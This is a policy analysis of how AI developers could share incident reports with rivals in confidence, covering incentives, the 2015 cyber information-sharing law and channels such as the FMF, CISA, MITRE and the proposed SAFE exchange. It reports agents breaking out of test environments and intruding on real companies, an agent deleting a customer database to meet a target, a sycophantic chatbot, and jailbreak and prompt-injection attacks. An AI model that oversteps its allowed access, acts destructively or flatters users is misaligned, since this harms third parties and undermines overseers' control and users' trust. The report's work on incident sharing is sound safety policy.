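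Suppose Alder expects to lose $50,000 if Birch's agent repeats Alder's mistake, because some customers will stop using coding agents altogether. Alder avoids that loss by warning Birch. Sharing the embarrassing report then costs Alder a net $70,000 instead of $120,000, so Alder would share it if Birch noticed half of withheld reports.

The prospect of regulation can also encourage rivals to share. If a developer expects one company's accident to bring new rules for everyone, it has a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, as long as it doesn't fear that officials will use its reports against it.

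Alder might also gain from Birch's failure. If customers blame Birch alone, some will switch to Alder, and Alder would give up that business by warning Birch. Whether rivals want to help each other therefore depends partly on whether customers and regulators blame the company or the technology. A bad product launch probably hurts mainly the company responsible. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks strangers is more likely to hurt the whole industry, so developers have more reason to share what they learn from breakouts.

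Some cooperation between rivals is possible, since the FMF's members compete directly and already exchange some threat information in confidence. This is stronger evidence that developers would share information about attacks than that they would share their own mistakes.

### What a trusted third party changes

Avin and colleagues suggest that until regulators require developers to share incidents, developers could do so anonymously through a trusted third party. This intermediary would need a secure way to receive reports and an open, consistent process for removing identifying details. Aviation and some other industries already use intermediaries for accident reports.

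Suppose Alder sends its most embarrassing report to such an intermediary, which removes Alder's name before passing it to Birch. If this cuts the chance of a damaging leak from 10% to 1%, the cost of reporting falls from $120,000 to $30,000. At that cost, Alder would share even if Birch noticed only one withheld report in ten. If Alder also expected to lose $50,000 from Birch repeating the mistake, it would gain by reporting even if Birch never shared anything in return.

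An intermediary can also make free riding easier to detect. Birch can't tell whether an anonymous report came from Alder, but the intermediary can count each member's reports and judge their quality. It could then exclude members that contribute nothing, although it would risk excluding a developer that had no failures to report.

The benefit depends on whether the intermediary can hide the sender's identity, which is easier among thousands of banks than among a few developers whose staff know each other's products. NGSS's dispute with CERT also shows that a company may quickly leave if it thinks an intermediary has mishandled its information.

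Anonymity can also reduce the value of the report. To hide Alder, the intermediary might have to remove the model's name, the training method and the details of the customer's task, all of which Birch may need. If the shortened report saves Birch only $25,000, it is worth less than the $30,000 Alder spends to send it. If all their reports were like that, the two developers would be better off without the exchange, unless each also stood to lose from the other's failures.

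## Does the law protect a company that shares?

A company that reports an incident may lose customers, and the people harmed could quote the report in a lawsuit. A regulator could use it to impose a fine, and a journalist could request a copy from any government agency that has one. If the company shared the report with rivals, someone could also accuse them of colluding. The 2015 Act removes much of this risk for information about attacks on computer systems. It probably covers part of a report about an AI agent that broke into somebody else's systems, but almost none of a report about a chatbot that flatters its users.

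These worries predate the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. The law firm Cadwalader's summary, *President Obama Signs Cybersecurity Act of 2015 to Encourage Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, lists public-records requests, antitrust law, individuals' privacy and enforcement by regulators among the obstacles to sharing at the time. Congress kept sharing voluntary and offered legal protection to companies that follow certain rules.

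### What information the Act covers

The protections apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that a company shares for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. The Act now takes these definitions from section 650 of title 6 of the US Code, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's document site.

A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. Congress excluded speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate consumer terms of service or a consumer licence.

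A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes methods of defeating a security control, ways of tricking a legitimate user into helping an intruder, the harm an incident caused, and other attributes of a threat. The list also includes security vulnerabilities, which are features of hardware, software, processes or procedures that could help someone defeat a security control, even if nobody has exploited them yet. This definition is much broader than that of an indicator of compromise. After the attack with the false invoice, the bank could share both the server's address and an account of how the malware got past its mail filter.

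A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition in CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 6* excludes measures that seriously harm someone else's system, or give unauthorised access to it, without the owner's consent. The bank can therefore share a firewall rule, but not a program that breaks into the criminals' server and erases it.

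Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The bank would have to take out the name of the employee who opened the invoice, unless that name helped to explain the attack.

### What each protection does

| Protection | Effect | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving the information | The company followed the Act's rules, and generally used the DHS process if it reported to the federal government |
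| Antitrust | Rivals can exchange the information without violating antitrust law | They did so to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat |
| Public records | Agencies can't release the information under federal or state public-records laws | The company shared it with the government under the Act |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Sharing doesn't waive either | The recipient is the federal government |
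| Regulators | Governments can't use the information to regulate or punish the company's lawful activities | The activities were lawful; agencies may still use the information when writing cybersecurity rules |

The first protection covers sharing information about an incident, but not the incident itself. A customer can't sue the bank for sending a report to FS-ISAC, but can still sue it for having poor security. Even if the freight company's lost database qualified for protection, its customers could still sue over the lost records.

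A company that reports to the federal government generally has liability protection only if it uses the process that DHS runs, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2016). The exception is a regulated company that tells its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat. An AI developer that emailed an indicator directly to CAISI would probably not be protected, since CAISI neither runs the DHS process nor regulates the developer. Sharing with another company or a private center doesn't require the DHS process.

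By contrast, the privilege provision doesn't help a company that reports only to an ISAC, because it covers disclosures to the federal government. The company would have to rely on the ordinary privilege rules, which give less protection.

Besides network defence, agencies can also use the information to respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes the Act more narrowly, as limiting agencies to cybersecurity purposes.

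The Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, as CNA notes. An AI developer could rely on this protection to search its network for intruders. Reading customers' conversations to see whether a model flatters them would serve a different purpose, so the developer would need another legal basis.

### How the definitions apply to AI

The same rules apply when an incident involves AI. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) says the Act may cover AI-related information if it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*.

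No court or agency appears to have decided how that test applies to an agent that acts without instructions or to a sycophantic model. What follows is therefore analysis, and a company's lawyers could reasonably reach different conclusions:

| Information | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a prompt injection and the web page that hid it | Yes | They describe a method of exploiting a vulnerability |
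| Addresses an agent used to break into another company | Probably | They identify a threat, unless a threat requires a human attacker |
| Software flaw through which the agent escaped its test environment | Almost certainly | It is a vulnerability, whoever exploits it |
| Training reward that encouraged the agent to break rules | Doubtful | A company can describe the break-in without it |
| The freight company's practice of leaving passwords in settings files | Probably | It is a weakness in a procedure that could defeat a security control |
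| An account that limits the freight company's agent to one folder | Probably | It is a defensive measure against that weakness |
| Training reward that made a chatbot sycophantic | No | It involves neither an unauthorised effort nor a weakness in security |

Prompt injection is the easiest case to call a cybersecurity threat because an outsider is trying to make a system do something its owner hasn't allowed. But a customer who persuades a chatbot to write something offensive may only have violated the terms of service, and Congress excluded violations of consumer terms from that category. The developer would have a stronger argument if the same trick had exposed another user's data.

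The sycophantic model also falls outside the law's protection. Flattery arguably harms the "integrity" of the information a chatbot produces, but OpenAI was entitled to change GPT-4o and released the update itself, so the harm didn't come from an unauthorised effort. A test for sycophancy doesn't count as a defensive measure either, because it doesn't detect a threat or a security vulnerability.

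The law would probably protect the freight company if it shared details of the weakness that let the agent reach the password and the new account that prevents a repeat. Protection would be less certain if the company explained why the agent put the space target above the age limit. That explanation may be the most useful part for other companies, since an agent with the same priorities could do damage without finding any password.

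### Does an "unauthorized effort" need a person?

For an agent that breaks into another company's system, much depends on whether software can make an "unauthorized effort".

The law's text gives some support to the view that an AI agent's intrusion can count as a threat. Congress defined a threat by an action and its possible effect, without mentioning a person or an intention. In the list of indicators, however, it used the word "malicious" for reconnaissance and for the commands that control malware. This suggests that Congress knew how to require ill will and chose not to in the general definition. The system's owner also hasn't authorised the entry, whether a criminal or an AI agent is responsible.

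Reading the Act to require a human attacker would also give victims a reason to delay warnings until they had identified the intruder, which would defeat much of the purpose of sharing. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion it had suffered, OpenAI hadn't yet traced it to its own agents. Under that reading, Hugging Face could have sent a warning that looked fully protected and learned later that it wasn't.

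On the other hand, "effort" usually implies that someone is trying to do something. If any harmful action by software counted as an effort, a faulty backup program that overwrites another company's files might be a cybersecurity threat, which seems too broad. The First Amendment exclusion also suggests that Congress had human conduct in mind. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents doesn't settle the question, because the agencies weren't interpreting the 2015 Act.

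The broader reading seems better for a break-in. An agent that looks for credentials, tries them and changes its approach when they fail is making an effort in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it has no malice, whereas a backup program running on a fixed schedule is not.

The company may not need to win this argument, because the Act lists vulnerabilities as a separate kind of indicator. A flaw that lets an agent out of a test environment would usually let a human intruder through too. A developer might also argue that the model's tendency to get around restrictions is itself a vulnerability, since it is a feature of software that could help defeat a security control. If that is right, the Act would cover a warning about the tendency. It is less likely to cover details of the reward that produced the tendency, because it covers only information "necessary" to describe the vulnerability,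 and another company can test for the behaviour without knowing how the model acquired it.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership organisation for sharing threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he could make a good argument that the Act's existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But he would like Congress to add definitions for things such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one. That seems sensible, because the person collecting the answers may use an ordinary account and never defeat a security control. However, updating the Act to cover these attacks wouldn't help a developer describe its own mistake.

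### What protects everything else

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier example, wants to tell its rival Birch how a training reward made Alder's coding agent sycophantic. The 2015 Act probably doesn't apply, so Alder needs other protection. Mondaq suggests contractual terms or government policies for companies that aren't sure the Act covers what they send to Gold Eagle. Similar arrangements could protect Alder, but each leaves a gap.

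The simplest protection is a contract in which Birch agrees to keep the report confidential. Alder can sue if Birch leaks it, though Alder may have difficulty proving how much business it lost. The contract binds only the companies that signed it, so if one of Alder's customers sues over bad advice from the agent, a court can still order Alder or Birch to produce the report. A regulator with the power to demand documents can do the same.

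Alder and Birch must also consider antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Exchanging a lesson about sycophancy is unlikely to violate it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of sharing cyber threat data, reasoning that such data is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

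A company's report about its own failure can reveal more about those plans. Alder might mention that it will delay its next model until it has fixed the reward. If Birch then delays its model too, a customer could claim that the two had agreed to stop competing for a while. The claim might fail, but defending against it would be expensive. A center can reduce the risk by removing launch dates, costs and product plans before it passes the report on. This precaution is useful even for indicators, because the 2015 Act doesn't allow competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or exchange customer lists.

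An antitrust exemption for AI developers would face opposition in Congress. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Senator Josh Hawley at a hearing on September 30, 2026, rejecting both an exemption and proposals to let the companies help write their own regulations. His concern was about collusion more broadly, but an exemption limited to sharing safety lessons would probably draw the same objection.

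Legal privilege is easy to lose. It protects confidential communications between Alder and its lawyers about legal advice, which may include the lawyers' investigation of the failure. If Alder shares that investigation with Birch, it will usually waive the privilege, and plaintiffs may then be able to obtain the investigation. Courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, but two rivals that merely want better agents would struggle to qualify. Alder could have its engineers write a separate factual report for Birch, which would keep the lawyers' advice private, but the report would not be privileged. Congress created a privilege for reports on patient safety, but AI developers have no equivalent.

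The details of the training reward may also be a trade secret, but only as long as Alder takes reasonable steps to protect them. A confidentiality agreement with Birch would be stronger evidence of such steps than a TLP label alone, because the label isn't legally binding. If someone publishes the details, Alder may be able to sue the person responsible but can't make the information secret again. Birch also takes a risk, because if it later uses a similar reward, Alder could accuse it of stealing the idea, even if Birch's engineers had developed it independently. Birch's lawyers might prefer that the engineers never read the report.

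Public-records laws generally don't apply to a private center, but they matter once a government body has a copy of the report. A federal agency that receives Alder's report can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, though the requester can challenge that decision in court. State laws differ, and a public university or city government that belongs to the center may have to answer requests for its own copy. When Alder sends the report, it may not know which members are subject to these laws.

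None of these arrangements prevents a regulator from using a report against its sender, and new liability rules could increase that risk. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill in October 2026 that would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking by its agent if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. A developer's report to a center could be used as evidence that it knew.

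The bill could also make companies wary of receiving reports. If Birch warned Alder that agents like theirs could break out of a common test environment, a court might decide that the warning gave Alder reason to know of the risk. Under the 2015 Act, receiving an indicator doesn't create a duty to act on it or warn others. No such rule covers reports outside the Act, and the existing rule might not prevent a court from treating an indicator as evidence of knowledge.

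The White House task force discussed companies' legal fears in November but did not create a new protection, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stresses. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* claims that the task force also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells software for building apps, and its claim needs confirmation from the government or an established news organisation. Even if the claim is correct, an agency's promise of leniency wouldn't stop a customer from suing.

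### The lapse and the short extensions

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025, as the federal government shut down. On November 12, Congress restored it until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed an extension on February 3 that runs to September 30. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) describes that extension as retroactive to the original expiry. Companies that shared information while the Act had lapsed therefore got protection afterwards, but they couldn't have counted on it when they sent their reports. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that Congress left the definitions and conditions unchanged.

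A further extension, signed on September 2, moved the Act's expiry date to December 11, 2026. As of December 3, the Act was still in force and Congress had not agreed on what would follow. Government funding has the same deadline, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on November 30 that another temporary funding law appeared inevitable and that the White House had proposed one that could run through March 31. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that a dispute over money for the war in Iran was complicating negotiations. A new funding law would extend the Act only if Congress included an extension in it, as it did in the earlier ones.

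If the Act expires again, its protection will continue for information that companies shared under it beforehand, but will not cover later reports unless Congress again acts retroactively.

The first lapse seems to have done less damage than many companies feared. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the lapse appeared to have a limited effect on sharing, and Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". This is some reason to doubt the strongest claims for the Act, but six weeks is a poor test. Companies still had contracts and habits from the previous decade, and many probably expected Congress to renew the law.

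Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing. That would matter a great deal for an AI-ISAC, which would have to persuade developers to join something new. It may also matter for Gold Eagle, which industry associations quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) consider "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. The associations were lobbying for an extension, but they also said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

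### Would the bills in Congress cover AI failures?

Members of both parties support a long extension. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act, which lawyers often call "CISA 2015", with CISA, the agency, which Paul criticises for its past efforts to influence content moderation.

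Peters has introduced two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. One makes no other changes, while the other would rename the Act and cover the 2025 lapse retroactively. A House committee unanimously approved a separate ten-year bill with some changes, but the full House has not taken it up.

The House passed an extension of the Act through 2035 as Section 1706 of its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes additions that include a definition of AI, updated procedures for sharing and provisions on AI used strictly for cybersecurity. These would clarify how companies can use AI to defend their networks. The description does not suggest that a company could use the Act to share a report on a sycophantic model.

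The defence bill was still pending on December 3. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls its future uncertain because the parties disagree about military spending and Iran. If the bill fails, a long extension may become more likely once Democrats take control of the Senate on January 3 and Paul loses his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Senator Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored his simpler bill.

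Congress could also extend the 2015 Act through an AI package. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft released in June would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The separate FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, but that requirement wouldn't by itself let them share the same information with rivals.

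Daniel favours renewing the existing Act for a few years while Congress works out what AI companies need to share. To protect a report like OpenAI's on GPT-4o, Congress would have to cover information that involves neither a cybersecurity threat nor a security vulnerability, which better definitions of attacks wouldn't do. It would then have to decide whether customers and regulators could still use that information.

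## Which confidential channels for AI exist, and what do they carry?

Companies can report AI incidents in confidence through at least three channels. Six large developers exchange information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). CISA accepts reports from the companies and governments in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, accepts them from anyone. All three deal mainly with attacks, though MITRE also invites reports of accidents. In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed a fourth channel, which would cover certain incidents whether intentional or not.

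### The developers' agreement

In March 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntarily share some safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The FMF also tried out a simpler kind of sharing by helping to notify researchers at other members when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse.

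Whatever a member shares under the agreement must fall into one of three categories:

| Category | What it covers | The FMF's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or "intended functionality" | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning and other attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods and cyber threat indicators |
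| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy |

A threat plainly needs an attacker, but the definitions of the other two categories leave some room for a failure that has none.

OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to flatter its users, so the model's sycophancy arguably compromised its intended functionality. A "weakness" also doesn't have to be something that anyone exploits. On that reading, OpenAI could have used the agreement to tell the other five companies how a reward based on thumbs-up ratings had gone wrong. But every example the FMF gives in this category is an attack, and it says the agreement is for key risks to national security and public safety. An overly agreeable chatbot doesn't obviously qualify.

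The model autonomy category looks more promising, at least for agents that break out of tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed they could work together without human direction and break into a real company. A developer could presumably report that its own model had these abilities. But the category covers what a model can do, and other developers would also need to know why the model did it without being asked.

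These are public summaries, and the agreement's own definitions may be wider or narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's examples also vary. Its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop mentioned only weapons and advanced hacking as capabilities of concern, leaving out model autonomy. Slides have little room, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in scope.

### What recipients may do with a report

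The agreement also restricts how members use what they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. Members may use the information to improve their threat detection, safeguards, monitoring and incident response plans. They may also use it to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, evaluate their models, develop them more safely, do safety research and write internal safety policies.

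These rules would suit failure reports better than the three categories do. "Safe development" includes creating training data to close known safety gaps, so a developer that heard about GPT-4o's sycophancy could train its next model to flatter less. It could also add a test for sycophancy under "model evaluations". Unlike TLP, the restrictions also address the worry that a competitor will use a report to plan its own products.

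They would be hard to enforce, though. A coding agent that stops deleting customers' files is both safer and a better product. If Birch's engineers read about Alder's mistake and then release a more reliable agent, Alder can't easily show that the engineers used the report for anything other than safety.

The FMF argues that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and early warning signs than official incident reporting is. It is referring to voluntary sharing in general, and it doesn't say that its own members exchange near misses.

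### What the members say they have shared

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published the first results of its information-sharing agreement in February 2026. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The FMF had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions about hacking or biology that could come from a researcher or from someone planning an attack. In May, the FMF said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

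All of this is self-reported. The FMF didn't say how many reports its members had exchanged, how many each company had sent or what the improvements were, so an outsider can't tell whether all six contribute or one or two send most of the reports. The claims are plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others and a developer can test it in minutes. But they mostly concern misuse and attacks. The safety protocols might include something a member learned from its own mistake, but the description is too vague to tell.

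The FMF plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In written evidence to a House subcommittee in June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, argued that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He counted the FMF's agreement, the ISACs and developers' voluntary arrangements with CAISI among those channels. He thinks building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution. The IT-ISAC made a similar case against a separate AI-ISAC. Both Meserole and the IT-ISAC run channels that they want the government to build on.

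### After the agents broke out

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was a good occasion to use the agreement, because other members were running tests similar to OpenAI's.

Anthropic learned from the incident and reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It announced this on July 30, the week after OpenAI's disclosure, and encouraged other developers to do the same review, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*.

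There is no public sign that the FMF's channel played a part in this. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, credits independent research and public disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators with bringing the recent incidents to light. That explains only how the public found out. OpenAI may have briefed the other members privately, and a confidential channel that works well might leave no trace. Anthropic would also have had to make its appeal in public to reach developers outside the FMF.

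The episode is still evidence of how useful a failure report can be to a rival. Knowing that such a failure had happened was enough for Anthropic to start searching its own records, and it didn't need to know how OpenAI had trained its agents. A developer could report that much in a two-line message without revealing anything about its training.

### Rivals against a common copier

The clearest case of rivals cooperating through the FMF concerns adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. Most other details come from unnamed sources.

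The companies want to spot the copying, identify who is responsible and stop them. If Anthropic blocks several hundred accounts for sending similar questions around the clock, the people behind them can take the same questions to OpenAI. If Anthropic shares the pattern and whatever it knows about the accounts, OpenAI can look for the same people before they have collected many answers.

Each company also has a lot of money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to one of the unnamed sources. Meserole adds a safety concern, that the copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. The companies hadn't provided evidence of how much Chinese developers' progress depended on copying, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but they clearly believe it is large enough to justify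 helping a competitor.

This resembles the earlier example in which Alder and Birch warn each other about a criminals' server, so it offers little evidence of whether the companies would admit their own mistakes.

The exchange suggests that legal doubt limits sharing without necessarily preventing it. The companies shared information even though it is unclear whether the 2015 Act covers distillation, but the unnamed sources said that uncertainty about antitrust law was holding them back. Meserole has asked for clearer guidance, especially on distillation. The antitrust worry is understandable, because competitors discussing which customers to cut off looks more like collusion than competitors sharing the addresses of malware servers.

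The FMF's rules on use raise a similar difficulty. Members may use shared information only for safety and security, but a company that stops others from copying its models also protects its revenue. Developers make distillation easier to fit within the agreement by describing it as a threat to national security, which would be harder to do with sycophancy.

### CISA's playbook

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025 invites a much larger group of companies to share information with the government. CISA prepared it through two tabletop exercises, in which about 150 people from industry, the federal government and other countries talked through invented incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the aim was to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents".

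The playbook gives partners checklists of what to include when they report an incident or vulnerability. The sender marks the report with a TLP label, and CISA can pass the information on without attributing it to the sender. An ISAC works similarly, except that its own staff do the job that a government agency does here. CISA asked partners to build the playbook into their incident response procedures and to suggest improvements.

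CISA's playbook excludes AI safety topics, so "beyond conventional" incidents seem to be new kinds of attack, such as data poisoning.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to look for fractures in X-rays. If an intruder tampers with the model so that it misses them, the hospital can fill in the checklist, and CISA can warn other hospitals. If the model starts missing the same fractures after a routine update, patients at other hospitals are in equal danger, but this is a safety problem, which the playbook isn't meant for.

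An agent's breakout involves both security and safety. Hugging Face could have used the playbook to report the intrusion it suffered, but OpenAI's finding about its training looks more like a safety topic.

### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative

MITRE started its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with companies including Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon Business. The initiative extends ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, which also includes case studies of real incidents.

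According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership in a community of trusted contributors, who receive "protected and anonymized data" about other organisations' incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes membership as the reward for a report, but MITRE promises only to consider the sender.

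The arrangement partly addresses free riding, because an organisation has to contribute before it can read what others have sent. But a member could submit one minor incident and then contribute nothing more, unless MITRE tracks what each member contributes.

Members see sanitised, technical reports, according to SecurityWeek. Such reports are better suited to attacks than to failures. If MITRE removed every detail that might identify the freight company, including what its agent was supposed to do, readers would learn only that an agent had deleted some records.

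MITRE based the format on STIX, the standard for threat data. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) names four kinds of information worth sharing: the AI artifacts affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the organisation detected the incident. The freight company could supply three of these and leave the attacker blank. None of the four is an obvious place to explain that the agent prioritised a space target over an age limit.

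MITRE has included failures more explicitly than either the FMF or CISA. Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* reported that the initiative would cover "threats, attacks, and accidents". MITRE's *Secure AI v2* (2025) set out a plan to circulate anonymised information about "attacks and failures in AI-enabled systems" in the following year. The same plan mentions identifying "AI security incidents", so MITRE may mostly have meant security failures.

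There appears to be no published count of the reports it has received, of accidents or anything else, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have accepted the invitation.

### The SAFE proposal

The breakouts of summer 2026 prompted a proposal that deals with agents' failures more directly. On August 4, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia assembled, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). People from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack, contributed. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), no widely adopted system exists for sharing AI "operational failures" in confidence and turning them into advice others can use.

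Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three: an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there. Members would also report some near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and an agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain an incident but wouldn't excuse the company from reporting it. The Hugging Face attack would clearly be reportable.

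A member would warn the affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate" and describe its fixes within 90. It would also have to keep a record of the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials. This would fill many of the gaps in an ordinary threat record, because investigators could see what the agent was told to do and what it did at each step. SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and could publish tests and settings for other companies.

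Near misses may be the most valuable data to share. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue". He adds that nobody publishes cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, though companies with similar agents would want to know about them.

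The reportable events are still narrower than the Linux Foundation's mention of operational failures suggests. The freight company's agent deleted the customer database but never left the company's server, so the deletion might not count, and GPT-4o's flattery certainly wouldn't.

It is also unclear whether the right companies would join. The draft offers no legal safe harbor for a company that reports something damaging, and the expectation of a public account within a month makes reporting riskier than it would be if reports stayed confidential. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But many of those people work for companies that sell security products or use AI, and have fewer escaped agents of their own to report. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* noted that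 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent when the alliance launched in late July, and without them SAFE would learn of many breakouts only from the victims.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Who takes part | What it carries | Rules on use and disclosure | Room for failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | Nine permitted uses, all for safety or security | Some, through "intended functionality" and "model autonomy", but nearly all the examples involve attacks or misuse |
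| Exchange on model copying, through the FMF | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Signs that someone is collecting a model's answers to copy it | Companies limit what they share because of doubts about antitrust law | None |
| CISA's playbook | Companies and governments in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities | TLP labels, and CISA can share without attribution | Little, since AI safety topics are out of scope |
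| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit; trusted contributors receive | Technical reports of incidents in working AI systems | MITRE anonymises the data and decides who may join | Yes in principle, but the record is built around attacks and there is no known count of accidents |
| SAFE (draft of August 2026) | Open to developers, deployers, cloud companies, researchers and others; governments may observe | Agents' unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information and some near misses | Confidential report first, then a public account where appropriate | Yes for breakouts, whatever the intent; probably not for sycophancy or damage inside the operator's own systems |

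## Have other industries shared accident lessons in confidence?

Airline crews, nuclear power companies and American hospitals all share lessons from accidents and near misses in confidence. Pilots send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Nuclear operators inspect one another through a private institute, and hospitals report to outside experts under a legal privilege. These systems can all work without an attacker to defend against, but they rely on things that AI developers mostly lack, such as thousands of possible senders, or a regulator that can offer to waive a penalty.

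### Pilots' reports to NASA

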